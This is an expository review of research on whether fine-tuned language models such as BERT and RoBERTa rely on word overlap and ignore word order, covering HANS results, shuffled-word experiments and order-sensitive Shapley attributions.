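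McCoy, Min and Linzen suggest that training on MNLI can reach many solutions that do equally well on the training objective, and that small chance differences decide which one a run reaches. They recommend comparing designs over several runs, because a single run can make a design look better or worse than it usually is.

### Two regions of the loss surface

Later researchers examined the same 100 models to see whether the better and worse runs had reached different kinds of solution. A network can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight. The loss, a measure of the network's error, is the height of a surface over that space, and training moves the point downhill.

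Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, drew straight lines between pairs of models and measured the loss along the way. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the points on the line between them are

θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, for α between 0 and 1.

The height of the barrier between them is the largest amount by which the loss on the line exceeds a weighted average of the losses at its ends:

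max over α of L(θ(α)) − [αL(θ_A) + (1 − α)L(θ_B)].

Juneja and colleagues first compared the five best and five worst runs on the non-entailed overlap pairs, which they call generalizing and heuristic models respectively. Lines between models in the same group crossed little or no barrier, while lines between models in different groups crossed a large one. The two groups therefore lie in separate basins of the surface. This was surprising because image classifiers that start from the same pretrained weights usually end up in a single basin.

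To sort all the runs, they used the highest barrier on any part of the line between two models as a distance, and grouped the models that were close together. They measured this on MNLI pairs alone. A run's position relative to the two groups predicted its accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs much better than the sharpness of its minimum did. (Sharpness is how fast the loss rises around a solution, which some researchers have linked to poor generalization.)

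The name "generalizing" somewhat overstates how well these models generalize. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models in the larger, generalizing basin are sensitive to phrase structure but tend to assume that a premise implies its own clauses, while models in the smaller, heuristic basin rely on unordered words. A run could thus avoid the crudest heuristic by relying on a subtler one. None of the 100 runs got more than 24% of the non-entailed constituent pairs right, and those that did better on these pairs tended to be in the heuristic basin.

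They also found that a training run can get trapped in a basin. Runs near the boundary sometimes drifted into the larger basin as training continued, but runs deep inside either basin moved further in. If this holds generally, researchers could predict early in training which strategy a model will end up with. They observed the drift in models trained to recognize paraphrased questions, though, so it is less certain that inference models behave the same way.

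Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the two kinds of run differ. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and tested the combination on MNLI, using the 190 pairs formed from the ten best and ten worst runs. Joining two models from the same group barely reduced accuracy at any layer. Joining a generalizing model to a heuristic one reduced accuracy only a little when the join was early, but significantly when it was more than about three quarters of the way up. Centered kernel alignment, which compares how two models' internal vectors vary over the same sentences, also separated the groups only in the later layers.

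So the two kinds of run seem to share most of their processing and to differ in how the last layers use the result. Brown and colleagues point out that both methods separate the groups with MNLI data alone, which is useful because challenge sets are expensive to build. But they chose the groups by HANS score, leaving out the 80 runs in between, and did not try to discover the groups from the representations.

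Less extreme comparisons give weaker relationships. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tests how well several measures of distance between runs' internal vectors track the runs' accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs. The rank correlations were about 0.4 in BERT's first layer and a little over 0.6 in its sixth. In *From Layers to Networks* (2026), where the models also differed in pretraining, the best measure's correlation with accuracy was at most 0.41 on a test of antonyms and 0.20 on a test of numerical reasoning. Comparing representations can help find runs that behave differently, but it can't yet replace a behavioural test.

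### From failure to heuristic

Researchers still interpret HANS scores much as McCoy and colleagues did. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tunes Llama-2-7B on MNLI and treats poor performance on HANS as a sign that a model is likely using the heuristics. This is a reasonable first guess, but some of the same errors could have other causes.

The easiest explanation to rule out is label merging. HANS accepts either "neutral" or "contradiction" as correct on a non-entailed pair, so merging the two labels can only raise a model's score there. The models failed on these pairs because they answered "entailment".

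Rare constructions explain some of the errors but not the most striking ones. A model might misread "The senators paid in the office danced" without using any heuristic, because the sentence is odd. But "The senators mentioned the artist" is an ordinary sentence, and in its original run BERT got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right.

Template artefacts are harder to rule out. Every hypothesis in HANS consists entirely of words from its premise, so the test contains no pairs in the same style with low overlap. A model that answered "entailment" to any short sentence about doctors and lawyers would get the same scores as one that counted shared words. Adding pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The judges visited the lawyer" would help to separate these explanations. BERT's score of 84% on MNLI shows that it does not answer "entailment" to everything, but MNLI's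 sentences look very different from those in HANS.

An experiment in *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) gives some support to the idea that models predict "entailment" by default. Bhargava and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI, selected the training pairs the models were least confident about, and introduced spelling errors into 30% of the content words. This reduces the number of exact word matches, so a model that counted matches should have predicted entailment less often. Instead, BERT's accuracy rose by 18 to 36 points on the entailed pairs and fell by 10 to 29 points on the contradictions, depending on the kind of error. RoBERTa showed the same pattern. Both models seem to favour entailment when their confidence is low, at least on these pairs. Bhargava and colleagues note that the remaining word overlap may still contribute to this tendency.

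Evidence from outside HANS suggests that its templates do not fully explain the failures. McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on an older set of comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog, which use different vocabulary and a different construction. BERT got all of the entailed pairs right but only about 27% of the others. In an example from MNLI itself, the premise says that a man leaves his horse behind and borrows another from his uncle. The hypothesis swaps the two horses' names, and all 100 runs got the pair wrong.

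The strict overlap rule doesn't fit BERT's results perfectly either, since it predicts 0% on every kind of non-entailed pair. BERT scored 49% on "if" clauses, but it could have done so by responding to the word "if", without analysing the sentence. It scored 0% when the hypothesis was the main clause, as in "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" with "The lawyer danced". Its 39% on conjunctions is better evidence of sensitivity to order. The results fit a strong tendency to treat high overlap as entailment, with exceptions for some words and arrangements.

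### Architecture or data

Decomposable Attention's design makes its failure on swapped sentences unavoidable. BERT became nearly perfect on HANS after retraining on similar pairs, so its design does not prevent it from giving the right answers. Pretraining also gives BERT information about who did what to whom. McCoy and colleagues think fine-tuning on MNLI, which is much smaller than the pretraining data, is unlikely to have removed this information. They argue that BERT more probably did not learn from MNLI how to apply the information to inference.

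MNLI contains some useful evidence. After training on the same data, SPINN did better than ESIM and Decomposable Attention on the non-entailed subsequence and constituent pairs, apparently because its grammatical trees helped it use that evidence. But the gain was small, and part of it may come from SPINN answering "entailment" less often, since it also did slightly worse on the entailed constituent pairs.

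Bhargava and colleagues tried to change the balance in both ways. On the data side, they selected training pairs that RoBERTa-large found hard. With about a quarter of MNLI's training data selected this way, the model did well on both MNLI and HANS. When they added another 13%, it no longer did well on HANS. They could not find such a subset for BERT-Base.

To test changes in design, the researchers kept the pretrained weights fixed and trained only small added modules, called adapters. BERT-Large scored 57% on HANS with adapters, compared with 72% with ordinary fine-tuning in the same software. Adapters should have helped if ordinary fine-tuning fails because it overwrites the grammatical information in BERT. Processing the premise and hypothesis in separate copies of BERT left the score near 50%.

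The 100 runs make it harder to choose between the two explanations, because they had the same design and the same data, yet some caught most swapped sentences and others caught none. MNLI has few counterexamples, which appears to allow BERT's training to end in several different solutions. A different design or better pretraining could make the good solutions easier to reach, and more counterexamples could make training less likely to settle on the bad ones.

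### Later fine-tuned models

Larger models and longer fine-tuning both improved results on the lexical overlap part. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI and tested them after one and six passes through the data. The table gives the median of six runs, with the average of the two halves in the last column:

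| Model | Passes | MNLI | Entailed overlap pairs | Non-entailed overlap pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% | 50% |
| BERT-Base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% | 53% |
| BERT-Large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% | 59% |
| BERT-Large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% | 75% |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% | 55% |
| RoBERTa-base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% | 87% |
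| RoBERTa-large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% | 91% |
| RoBERTa-large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% | 96% |

Bandel and colleagues measure reliance on the heuristic by the gap in accuracy between entailed and non-entailed pairs. For BERT-Base, the gap shrank from 93.7 to 18.5 points with longer training, and they conclude that models adopt the heuristic early and abandon it later. But BERT-Base's average accuracy rose by only about two points. It had mostly become more likely to answer "non-entailment", whether or not that was correct. RoBERTa-base improved much more on the non-entailed pairs and lost almost nothing on the entailed ones, as we would expect if it had learned to tell them apart.

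Accuracy on MNLI barely changed in the meantime, so a researcher who stopped training when it levelled off would have missed most of the improvement. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) likewise reports that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improves its HANS score. An earlier study cited by Bhargava and colleagues traces the benefit of longer training to the few pairs in MNLI that resemble those in HANS. Without those pairs, longer training did not help. Dependence on so few pairs would explain why a model is slow to stop relying on the heuristic.

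Larger models do better on HANS only beyond a certain size. In Bhargava and colleagues' experiments, four versions of BERT with between 4 and 42 million weights all scored between 50% and 52% overall. The training software also affected scores. BERT-Base averaged 54% with a standard training program and 69% with their own, although the model design was the same and the MNLI scores were almost equal. Other published HANS scores for BERT-Base ranged from 50% to 62.5%. RoBERTa-large scored 80% and 82% in their two versions, compared with 75.7% in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022). Small differences between HANS scores from different laboratories therefore mean little.

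Changing the training objective can also help. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) first trained a very small BERT, which learned the shortcuts, and then trained a normal BERT in combination with it, so that the normal BERT learned less from pairs the shortcuts already solved. The normal BERT's accuracy on non-entailed constituent pairs rose from 18% to 54%, but its accuracy on entailed ones fell from 99% to 86%.

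The stronger models largely solved the lexical overlap part but not the other two. *Investigating Transfer Learning in Multilingual Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that RoBERTa scored 77.6% overall, with 99.7% on the entailed pairs and 55.5% on the non-entailed pairs. It scored 95.6% on lexical overlap, 68.1% on subsequence and 69.2% on constituent. Since it got nearly all the entailed pairs right, it must have got about 91% of the non-entailed pairs right in the lexical overlap part but under 40% in each of the other two.

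*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in 19 models of up to 13 billion weights. Among models that scored at least 85% on their original task, the best results were 98.9% on lexical overlap, 70.3% on subsequence and 71.2% on constituent. (The paper also lists 98.9% for HANS as a whole, but if the three parts are equal in size, the overall score cannot exceed the average of these best results, which is about 80%.) The constituent pairs often depend on what words such as "if", "said" and "probably" imply, so a model that has learned to track subjects and objects can still fail them.

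Better training data may close more of the gap. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B, a model with 11 billion weights, on WANLI, a newer inference dataset. The model scored 78.3% on WANLI and showed no marked drop on any part of HANS. This is some evidence that the older datasets were a large part of the problem, although a model that starts with a lower score has less room to drop.

Small models trained on MNLI still fail on HANS in 2026. Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, used distillation, which trains a small "student" model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. Their two students, a DeBERTa-v3 model with 71 million weights and a Qwen2.5 model with 494 million, both scored about 82% on MNLI and 52% on HANS. Adding paraphrases of the training pairs, and giving more weight to those on which the larger model's answers stayed stable, raised the HANS scores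 to 61% for the DeBERTa student and 55% for the Qwen student. The paraphrases alone produced almost all of the DeBERTa student's gain.

With 50,000 training examples, the same method reached 68% and 66%. Kannangara and Dutta do not report ordinary distillation at that size, so the extra data may account for much of the rise. The students were probably not guessing, given their accuracy on MNLI, but they may have answered "entailment" nearly every time. Checking this would require separate HANS scores for entailed and non-entailed pairs, and Kannangara and Dutta give only overall scores.

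## Tests with shuffled words

Researchers can run a cruder test than HANS on any dataset, without writing special sentences. They shuffle the words of an input and check whether the model still gives the same answer. A bag-of-words model always will, because shuffling does not change its input. If another model also keeps its answer, it did not need the original order to reach it, though it may still use order when the sentence is intact.

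### Shuffling the test sentences

Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, ran this test on GLUE, a widely used collection of language-understanding tasks. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six tasks with two labels each. For each model, they kept only test items it had answered correctly, half with each label, then shuffled the words of one sentence in each item. The table gives the percentage of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the three models. Random answers would match the original ones 50% of the time. The last column gives the results of a milder change, swapping two nouns.

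| Task | What the model decides | Kept after shuffling | Kept after noun swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| RTE | Whether a text implies a sentence | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| SST-2 | Whether a film review is positive | 84.0% | 97.8% |
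| QNLI | Whether a passage answers a question | 89.4% | 94.3% |

The low figure on CoLA reflects good behaviour. The models correctly labelled nearly all the shuffled sentences ungrammatical, so their answers changed for the half that had been grammatical before shuffling.

For the same reason, some of the other figures are weaker evidence than they look. When one of two texts is gibberish, "no" is a sensible answer to whether they match, and a model that gave that answer every time would keep half its original answers. But even if the models kept every "no", they must also have kept at least 51% of their "yes" answers on RTE and 79% on QNLI. One QNLI passage states how long a man named Phillips managed the Apollo programme. After a noun swap changed the question to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", a RoBERTa model still classified the passage as answering it.

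Pham and colleagues checked whether single words could decide how RoBERTa classified film reviews. They took the sentences that RoBERTa classified correctly in all five of their shuffles, about 65% of the test set, and found the most important word in each with LIME, which masks words and measures how the model's confidence changes. When a dictionary of opinion words listed that word as positive, such as "thrilling", the review was always positive. When it listed the word as negative, the review was negative 94% of the time.

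They estimate that one such word is enough to predict the label of at least 60% of the test set. The dictionary listed only about 57% of the top words, so the estimate seems to assume that the rest are equally predictive. Relying on these words is mostly appropriate in this task.

On tasks with two texts, the models appear to match words between the texts. RoBERTa has 144 attention heads, which each compute their own attention weights. Pham and colleagues found 15 heads that gave their highest weights to similar words in the question and the passage, such as "manage" and "managed", wherever the words stood. Switching off these 15 reduced accuracy on the QNLI items from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads reduced it only to 97.0%. This is better evidence of word matching than the shuffling results, because the words in these items were not shuffled.

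### Shuffled inference

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on MNLI and then sorted the words of each hypothesis alphabetically. The model gave 79.1% of the sentence pairs the same label as before, with an average confidence of about 95%. Far fewer labels would have stayed the same if the model had given every sorted hypothesis one default label.

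They also replaced each hypothesis with the words of its premise, sorted alphabetically. The model labelled 90.5% of these pairs as entailment, as the lexical overlap heuristic predicts. The words came from ordinary MNLI premises, so the HANS templates cannot explain this result.

Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both sentences of each pair 100 times, never leaving a word in its original place. Their best-known figure is that RoBERTa-large gave the right label to at least one of the 100 versions for 98.7% of MNLI pairs, although it got only 90.6% of the intact pairs right. That figure means little. A model that picked one of three labels at random would succeed at least once with probability

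1 − (2/3)¹⁰⁰,

which is almost exactly 1.

A more useful figure is the average share of shuffled versions that a model got right, for pairs it had got right when intact. This would be 100% for a bag-of-words model and about 33% for random guessing. RoBERTa-large scored 70.7%, a little over halfway between the two. DistilBERT, a smaller model, scored 77.5%, and InferSent, an older design that is not a transformer, scored 84.2%. RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of the three, was therefore also the least like a bag of words. RoBERTa scored 72.6% on a Chinese inference dataset, so the effect is not limited to English.

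The transformers got about 66% right even in the shuffles that preserved the fewest pairs of neighbouring words. Some pairs may remain side by side after a shuffle, which could help a model.

People do worse on such text, though the comparisons are rough. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts in inference, who got 58% and 38% right. The researchers had chosen only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its score on this sample was necessarily 100%. Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to reconstruct the text of 450 damaged pairs as best they could and label them. The crowdworkers got 35% right, compared with 77% for intact pairs, but many of the damaged pairs had missing or repeated words, not just shuffled ones.

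### Shuffling the pretraining text

All of these transformers had been pretrained on normal text. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) tested how much that mattered by pretraining RoBERTa from scratch on books and Wikipedia with the words shuffled within every sentence, then fine-tuning it on task data in normal order.

Across the tasks scored by accuracy, this model scored only 3.3 points below one pretrained on the same text in normal order. The tasks included PAWS, a paraphrase test that swaps words to create sentence pairs with high overlap but different meanings. The researchers conclude that pretraining helps mainly by teaching a model which words occur together. As a control, they pretrained another model on words drawn at random according to their frequency, which removes information about which words occur together. That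 model scored 18 points below the normal one.

The shuffled model evidently learned some word order in fine-tuning. When the researchers shuffled the fine-tuning data as well, accuracy on intact test items fell noticeably on every task except QQP and QNLI, though models could still exceed 80% on MNLI. Gupta and colleagues found something similar with a normally pretrained RoBERTa. After fine-tuning only on shuffled MNLI pairs, it reached about 97% of its usual accuracy on intact pairs.

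The drop in performance was much greater without fine-tuning. One test of subject-verb agreement used sentences with at least one other noun between the subject and the verb. A model was right if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one. The normal model was right 91.2% of the time and the shuffled model 59.0%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second agreement test, in which random words replaced some of the originals, the two models scored about the same (68.7% and 68.1%), but the scores varied widely between training runs.

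Sinha and colleagues also pretrained a model on normal text without position vectors. It did far worse than the model that had position vectors but was pretrained only on shuffled text, which is puzzling if word order matters so little. Position vectors were apparently useful even when the words were out of order.

### The order that survives a shuffle

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*. Language models split many words into pieces before processing them. The earlier researchers shuffled whole words before splitting them, so the pieces of each word stayed together and in order, and a model could learn from them which positions are next to each other. In short sentences, words that belong together also often end up side by side again after shuffling.

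Shuffling the word pieces themselves still left some information about order, but less. Short and long sentences tend to use different words ("thank" is common in short, formulaic sentences), so the words give some indication of where a sentence ends.

To measure what the shuffled model had learned, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence from the model's vectors for those words. With 10,000 training examples, the classifier was right 80.4% of the time for the normal model, 71.8% for the shuffled model and 50.2% for the model without position vectors. The shuffled model's vectors clearly contain information about word position. This does not establish that the model learned English word order, because the classifier could succeed even if the vectors only retained each word's place in the input.

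Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, point to a different kind of surviving order. They measured local damage by how many pairs of neighbouring characters survive, on a scale where 1 means all of them. They measured global damage by the average distance that characters move, as a share of the text's length:

(1/k²) Σ |p′(j) − p(j)|,

where k is the number of characters, and p(j) and p′(j) are the positions of character j before and after the change.

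Shuffling the words of "The scholar is typesetting" into "scholar typesetting is The" moves characters by an average of 29% of the text's length but leaves a local score of 0.92. Swapping neighbouring letters to get "heT cshlori sa typeesttnig" moves them by only 4% but leaves a local score of 0.32. Across 50 versions of the GLUE tests, models' accuracy correlated strongly with the local score and only weakly with the global score. In *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages*, Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2022) found broadly the same pattern in more than 120 languages, with a few caveats.

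This finding is a weak defence of the models, because local order in this sense is mostly spelling. Shuffling words does little damage because it leaves the words intact, and one would expect the same of a bag-of-words model. Clouâtre and colleagues conclude that much of GLUE may be solvable from the words alone. Pham and colleagues provide better evidence that the order of neighbouring words matters. When they shuffled sentences in blocks of three words, models kept 85.2% of their answers on RTE, compared with 75.7% when every word moved separately.

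### When word meaning does not settle the answer

Ravishankar and colleagues also tested the shuffled model on harder tasks. In some items, the model must decide whom a pronoun refers to, as in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." Sid and Mark are equally plausible in either role, so the answer depends on who explained the theory to whom. The table compares results from two of their tests with earlier results from Sinha and colleagues. ReCoRD is a reading-comprehension test, and WinoGrande has pronoun items like the one about Sid. The ReCoRD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit, and the others are accuracies in percent.

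| Pretraining | MNLI | PAWS | Agreement | ReCoRD | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1 | 94.5 | 91.2 | 73.5 | 62.9 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 82.6 | 89.7 | 59.0 | 61.1 | 55.7 |
| Words drawn at random | 71.9 | 58.6 | 65.4 | 31.0 | 51.7 |
| Normal text, no position vectors | 63.4 | 57.2 | not tested | 23.8 | 52.7 |

Shuffling lowered the score by 12.4 points on ReCoRD, compared with 3.5 on MNLI. Both ReCoRD and WinoGrande had been filtered to remove items that a model could solve from simple cues. Fine-tuning did not make up the loss on these tests, so a small loss on GLUE may reflect the GLUE tests themselves more than what models learn in pretraining.

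Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) isolate the cases where word order is essential in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*. A reader can tell who did the chopping in "The chef chopped the onion" from the words alone, but needs their order to tell in "The onion chopped the chef". Sentences like the first are far more common, so an average over ordinary text hides how a model handles sentences like the second.

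The researchers trained a small classifier for each layer of BERT to tell from a noun's vector whether the noun was a subject or an object. They trained the classifiers on 1,728 nouns from ordinary sentences and tested them on sentences whose subject and object had been swapped. In the early layers, the vectors mostly reflected whether a noun is usually a subject or an object. In the later layers, the classifiers could distinguish an onion that chops from an onion that is chopped, even though the two sentences contained the same words. GPT-2 gave similar results.

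Next, they scrambled sentences so that no word moved more than two places, and trained and tested classifiers on these. Accuracy fell almost to chance for nouns in unusual roles, but held up for nouns in their usual roles, where the words alone were still enough to identify the role. Every word stayed close to its original position, so the drop means that approximate position was not enough to identify the subject.

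These results are about pretrained BERT, so they do not conflict with its failures after fine-tuning on MNLI. But they rule out the claim that BERT is a bag-of-words model in general.

### Training models to reject scrambled text

A model that is insensitive to word order can be trained to detect shuffling. Pham and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to detect sentences in which two words were swapped, then fine-tuned it on five GLUE tasks. The models became much more sensitive to shuffling, but their accuracy on intact items barely changed. The largest average gain was one point, on RTE. Gupta and colleagues added an "invalid" label to the training data. Their RoBERTa model then identified 97.1% of damaged MNLI pairs, while its accuracy on intact pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%.

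Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, extended the idea. For every normal training example, they added a copy labelled "invalid", with its words rearranged singly or in blocks of two or three. After this training on MNLI, BERT rejected 99.2% of pairs with fully shuffled premises, 94.5% of those with premises rearranged in blocks of three, and only 1.4% of normal pairs. It detected shuffled sentences about equally well in an inference dataset not used in training.

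The method also raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 0.6% to 38.1% for non-entailed subsequence pairs, and from 2.7% to 11.5% for non-entailed constituent pairs. Accuracy on the entailed pairs in those two parts stayed above 99%. In the lexical overlap part, accuracy rose substantially on non-entailed pairs but fell on entailed ones. Al-Negheimish and colleagues call this fall surprising and suggest that the model may have stopped using the overlap shortcut.

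If so, the model stopped using the shortcut without fully learning what should replace it. A model that compared who did what to whom would accept that "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer", whereas one that had only become less likely to accept rearranged words might reject it. Forced Invalidation trains a model to separate English from gibberish, but "The lawyers visited the doctors" and "The doctors visited the lawyers" are both grammatical English, and nothing in the added examples requires the model to tell their meanings apart.

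### Large language models: fault or skill

Whether a model should reject scrambled text is debatable. Pham and colleagues think an ideal model would reject it or answer at random, but they note that people can be insensitive to word order too, especially when one reading is much more plausible than another. Ravishankar and colleagues describe an experiment in which the brain's language network responded about as strongly to scrambled sentences as to normal ones, as long as words that belonged together stayed close. *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) treats tolerance of reordered text as an ability that large language models share with people.

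Some of this tolerance seems to involve the model actively repairing its input. *Word Form Matters* (2025) scrambled the letters within words and compared the vector for each scrambled word with the vector for the original at each layer of a large language model. The model gradually recovered the word's meaning from layer to layer, though less well when the letters were more heavily scrambled.

Restoring the original order is harder. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, asked twelve large language models to restore scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and explain their meaning. They chose 3,543 expressions with only one accepted order, which made the answers easy to score, and presented each in all 23 wrong orders.

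Without step-by-step reasoning, the models restored 12% to 31% of the inputs. Picking one of the other 23 arrangements at random would succeed about 4% of the time. Reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2 from 20% to 62%, but it helped most models far less and made one worse. The average for Korean was 5.7%, probably because a single Korean syllable conveys less of the meaning than a Chinese character does.

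Kang and colleagues report that models often explained a fixed expression correctly but failed to put its words in order, so a model can recover meaning from scrambled text without recovering the word order. However, fixed expressions test vocabulary as much as grammar, and the strongest models of late 2026 came out after these experiments.

A confident answer to shuffled input is a fault when it depends on something the words leave open. A reader can safely guess who did the chopping in "chopped the onion chef the", and a model that does the same has a useful skill. But nobody can tell who visited whom from "visited the doctors lawyers the", so a model shouldn't be confident in an answer that depends on it. Most shuffling experiments mix the two kinds of input. The high confidence that Gupta and colleagues measured is worrying mainly for the second kind.

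### Strange inputs and easy items

Shuffled text is unlike normal training data, so a model may change its answer because the text is unfamiliar and not because information about word order is lost. There is a hint of this in the pretraining study by Sinha and colleagues. When they fine-tuned models on shuffled data and tested them on intact text, the normally pretrained model did worse on three tasks than the one pretrained on shuffled text. They suspect that the normal model represented shuffled and intact sentences so differently that what it learned from the shuffled ones did not carry over to the intact ones.

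An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model might ignore order or might infer the most likely order from the words and use that. Inferring the order works for the chef and the onion but not for the doctors and the lawyers. Sinha and colleagues add that a model that does this would still lack something essential, because syntax concerns a sentence's actual order, not its most likely one.

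The benchmarks also make the results hard to interpret, because even a sound model should keep its answer when the words alone are enough to determine it. *Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024), which found only slight differences among models pretrained on text shuffled in various ways, lists three possible explanations for such results: the tasks may not need word order, the models may not rely on it, or the shuffling may not destroy it. Al-Negheimish and colleagues found evidence of the first on SWAG, a test in which a model chooses the most likely continuation of a short description. Scrambling the opening sentence made little difference, and a model could answer 60% of the items without that sentence.

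Swapping two nouns avoids some of these problems, because the sentence usually remains grammatical. But Pham and colleagues counted how many answers stayed the same without counting how many should have changed. Swapping two nouns in a film review rarely turns praise into criticism, so the 97.8% of answers that stayed the same on SST-2 may nearly all have been correct.

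## Attribution that separates word occurrence from word order

Lu and Datta introduced order-sensitive Shapley values (OSV), which score separately how much of a model's answer came from the words and how much from their order. Shuffling a sentence shows only whether the answer changes. OSV extends a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members.

### Shapley values

Suppose n players earn money together, and any group S of them would earn v(S) without the rest. Let the players join one at a time in random order, and credit each player with the rise in earnings when they join. The Shapley value of player i is this rise, averaged over all orders of joining:

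φ_i = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where N is the set of all players. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

To explain a model's output, researchers treat the words as players in a game, where v(S) is the model's output when it receives only the words in S and the others are replaced with something uninformative. *Shapley in Context* (Chen and Guo, 2026) applied this to FinBERT, a version of BERT that rates the tone of financial text from −1 to 1. FinBERT gave 0.94 to a sentence about a company reporting strong earnings for the quarter, and −0.04 to a bland sentence about a financial statement. Of the 0.98 difference, "strong" received 0.95, "earnings" 0.05 and the phrase about the quarter −0.02.

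These values add up to 0.98, the difference between the two ratings. Shapley values always sum to the output for the full input minus the output with every feature removed, a property called completeness. The Shapley value is the only rule that has this property and also gives equal credit to players who contribute equally, gives no credit to players who never contribute, and adds players' values when two games are added together.

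Ordinary Shapley values can miss the effect of word order, because they are computed by removing some words while the rest keep their places. A model whose output depends on "doctors" coming before "lawyers" can therefore get the same scores as one whose output depends only on both words being present.

### Making word order a player

OSV treats a sentence of n words as a game with 2n players. The players are two features of each word, an occurrence feature for its presence and an order feature for its position. Removing the occurrence feature replaces the word with another, while removing the order feature keeps the word in the sentence but lets it move.

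Lu and Datta define two ways to reorder words. Under the absolute-position intervention, words that keep their order features stay in place, and the others are shuffled among the remaining positions. If the sequence is a b c d, and a and b keep their order features, the possible results are a b c d and a b d c.

Under the relative-order intervention, the words that keep their order features can also shift together, as long as the distances between them stay the same. The same example now has six possible results, because the pair a b can be at the start, in the middle or at the end, with c and d filling the remaining positions in either order. An order feature gets credit only if the output depends on the word's position relative to other words. Comparing the two interventions can therefore reveal reliance on absolute position, and Lu and Datta use them this way for subject-verb agreement.

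In both cases, v(S) is an average over random arrangements and random replacement words. Completeness still holds, so the attributions for the occurrence and order features sum to the model's output for the real sentence minus its output for the baseline, in which both the words and their arrangement are random. If the words never move, every order feature gets zero attribution and OSV reduces to ordinary Shapley values.

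### A two-word example

Suppose a model outputs 1 if "a" comes before "b", and 0 if the order is reversed or either word is missing. On the input "a b", ordinary Shapley values give each word 1/2, because whichever word is added second raises the output from 0 to 1. A model that checks only that both words are present, in any order, gets the same values.

OSV has four players here. The output is 0 unless both words are present. If both are present but neither has its order feature, the two arrangements are equally likely, so the average output is 1/2. Under the absolute intervention, restoring either order feature raises the average output to 1, because only one position remains for the other word.

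An order feature therefore adds something only when both words are already present and the other order feature is not. That happens in 1/12 of the joining orders, and the gain is 1/2, so each order feature gets 1/24. The four values must sum to 1, which leaves 11/24 for each word. The same method gives the other rows:

| Model and input | Intervention | Each word | Each order feature |
|---|---|---|---|
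| Needs "a" before "b", input "a b" | Absolute | 11/24 | 1/24 |
| Needs "a" before "b", input "a b" | Relative | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Needs "a" before "b", input "b a" | Absolute | 1/24 | −1/24 |
| Ignores order, either input | Either | 1/2 | 0 |

OSV distinguishes the two models, but under the absolute intervention it gives the order features only a twelfth of the credit, even though reversing the words changes the output completely. A small order score is therefore weak evidence that a model makes little use of order.

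The third row helps interpret the HANS results. When the right words appear in the wrong order, the words raise the output and the order features lower it by the same amount. Even a model that handles order perfectly will have a positive score for word occurrence on such inputs, so the test is whether the order features cancel that score.

Lu and Datta expect order features to dominate in long sentences if a model returns a default answer whenever any order feature is missing. But if it also returns the default answer whenever any word is missing, all 2n features are equally necessary, so each gets 1/(2n) of the credit and the words still get half.

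### A test with known answers

The right attribution for BERT isn't known in advance, so Lu and Datta first tested OSV on small networks trained on artificial tasks. The inputs were sequences of eight symbols from a set of 200. One task was to detect whether the first two symbols matched, another whether any two neighbouring symbols matched, and a third whether any two symbols matched anywhere in the sequence. For each task, Lu and Datta trained five LSTMs (an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time) and five small transformers. Average accuracy was at least 98% on every task.

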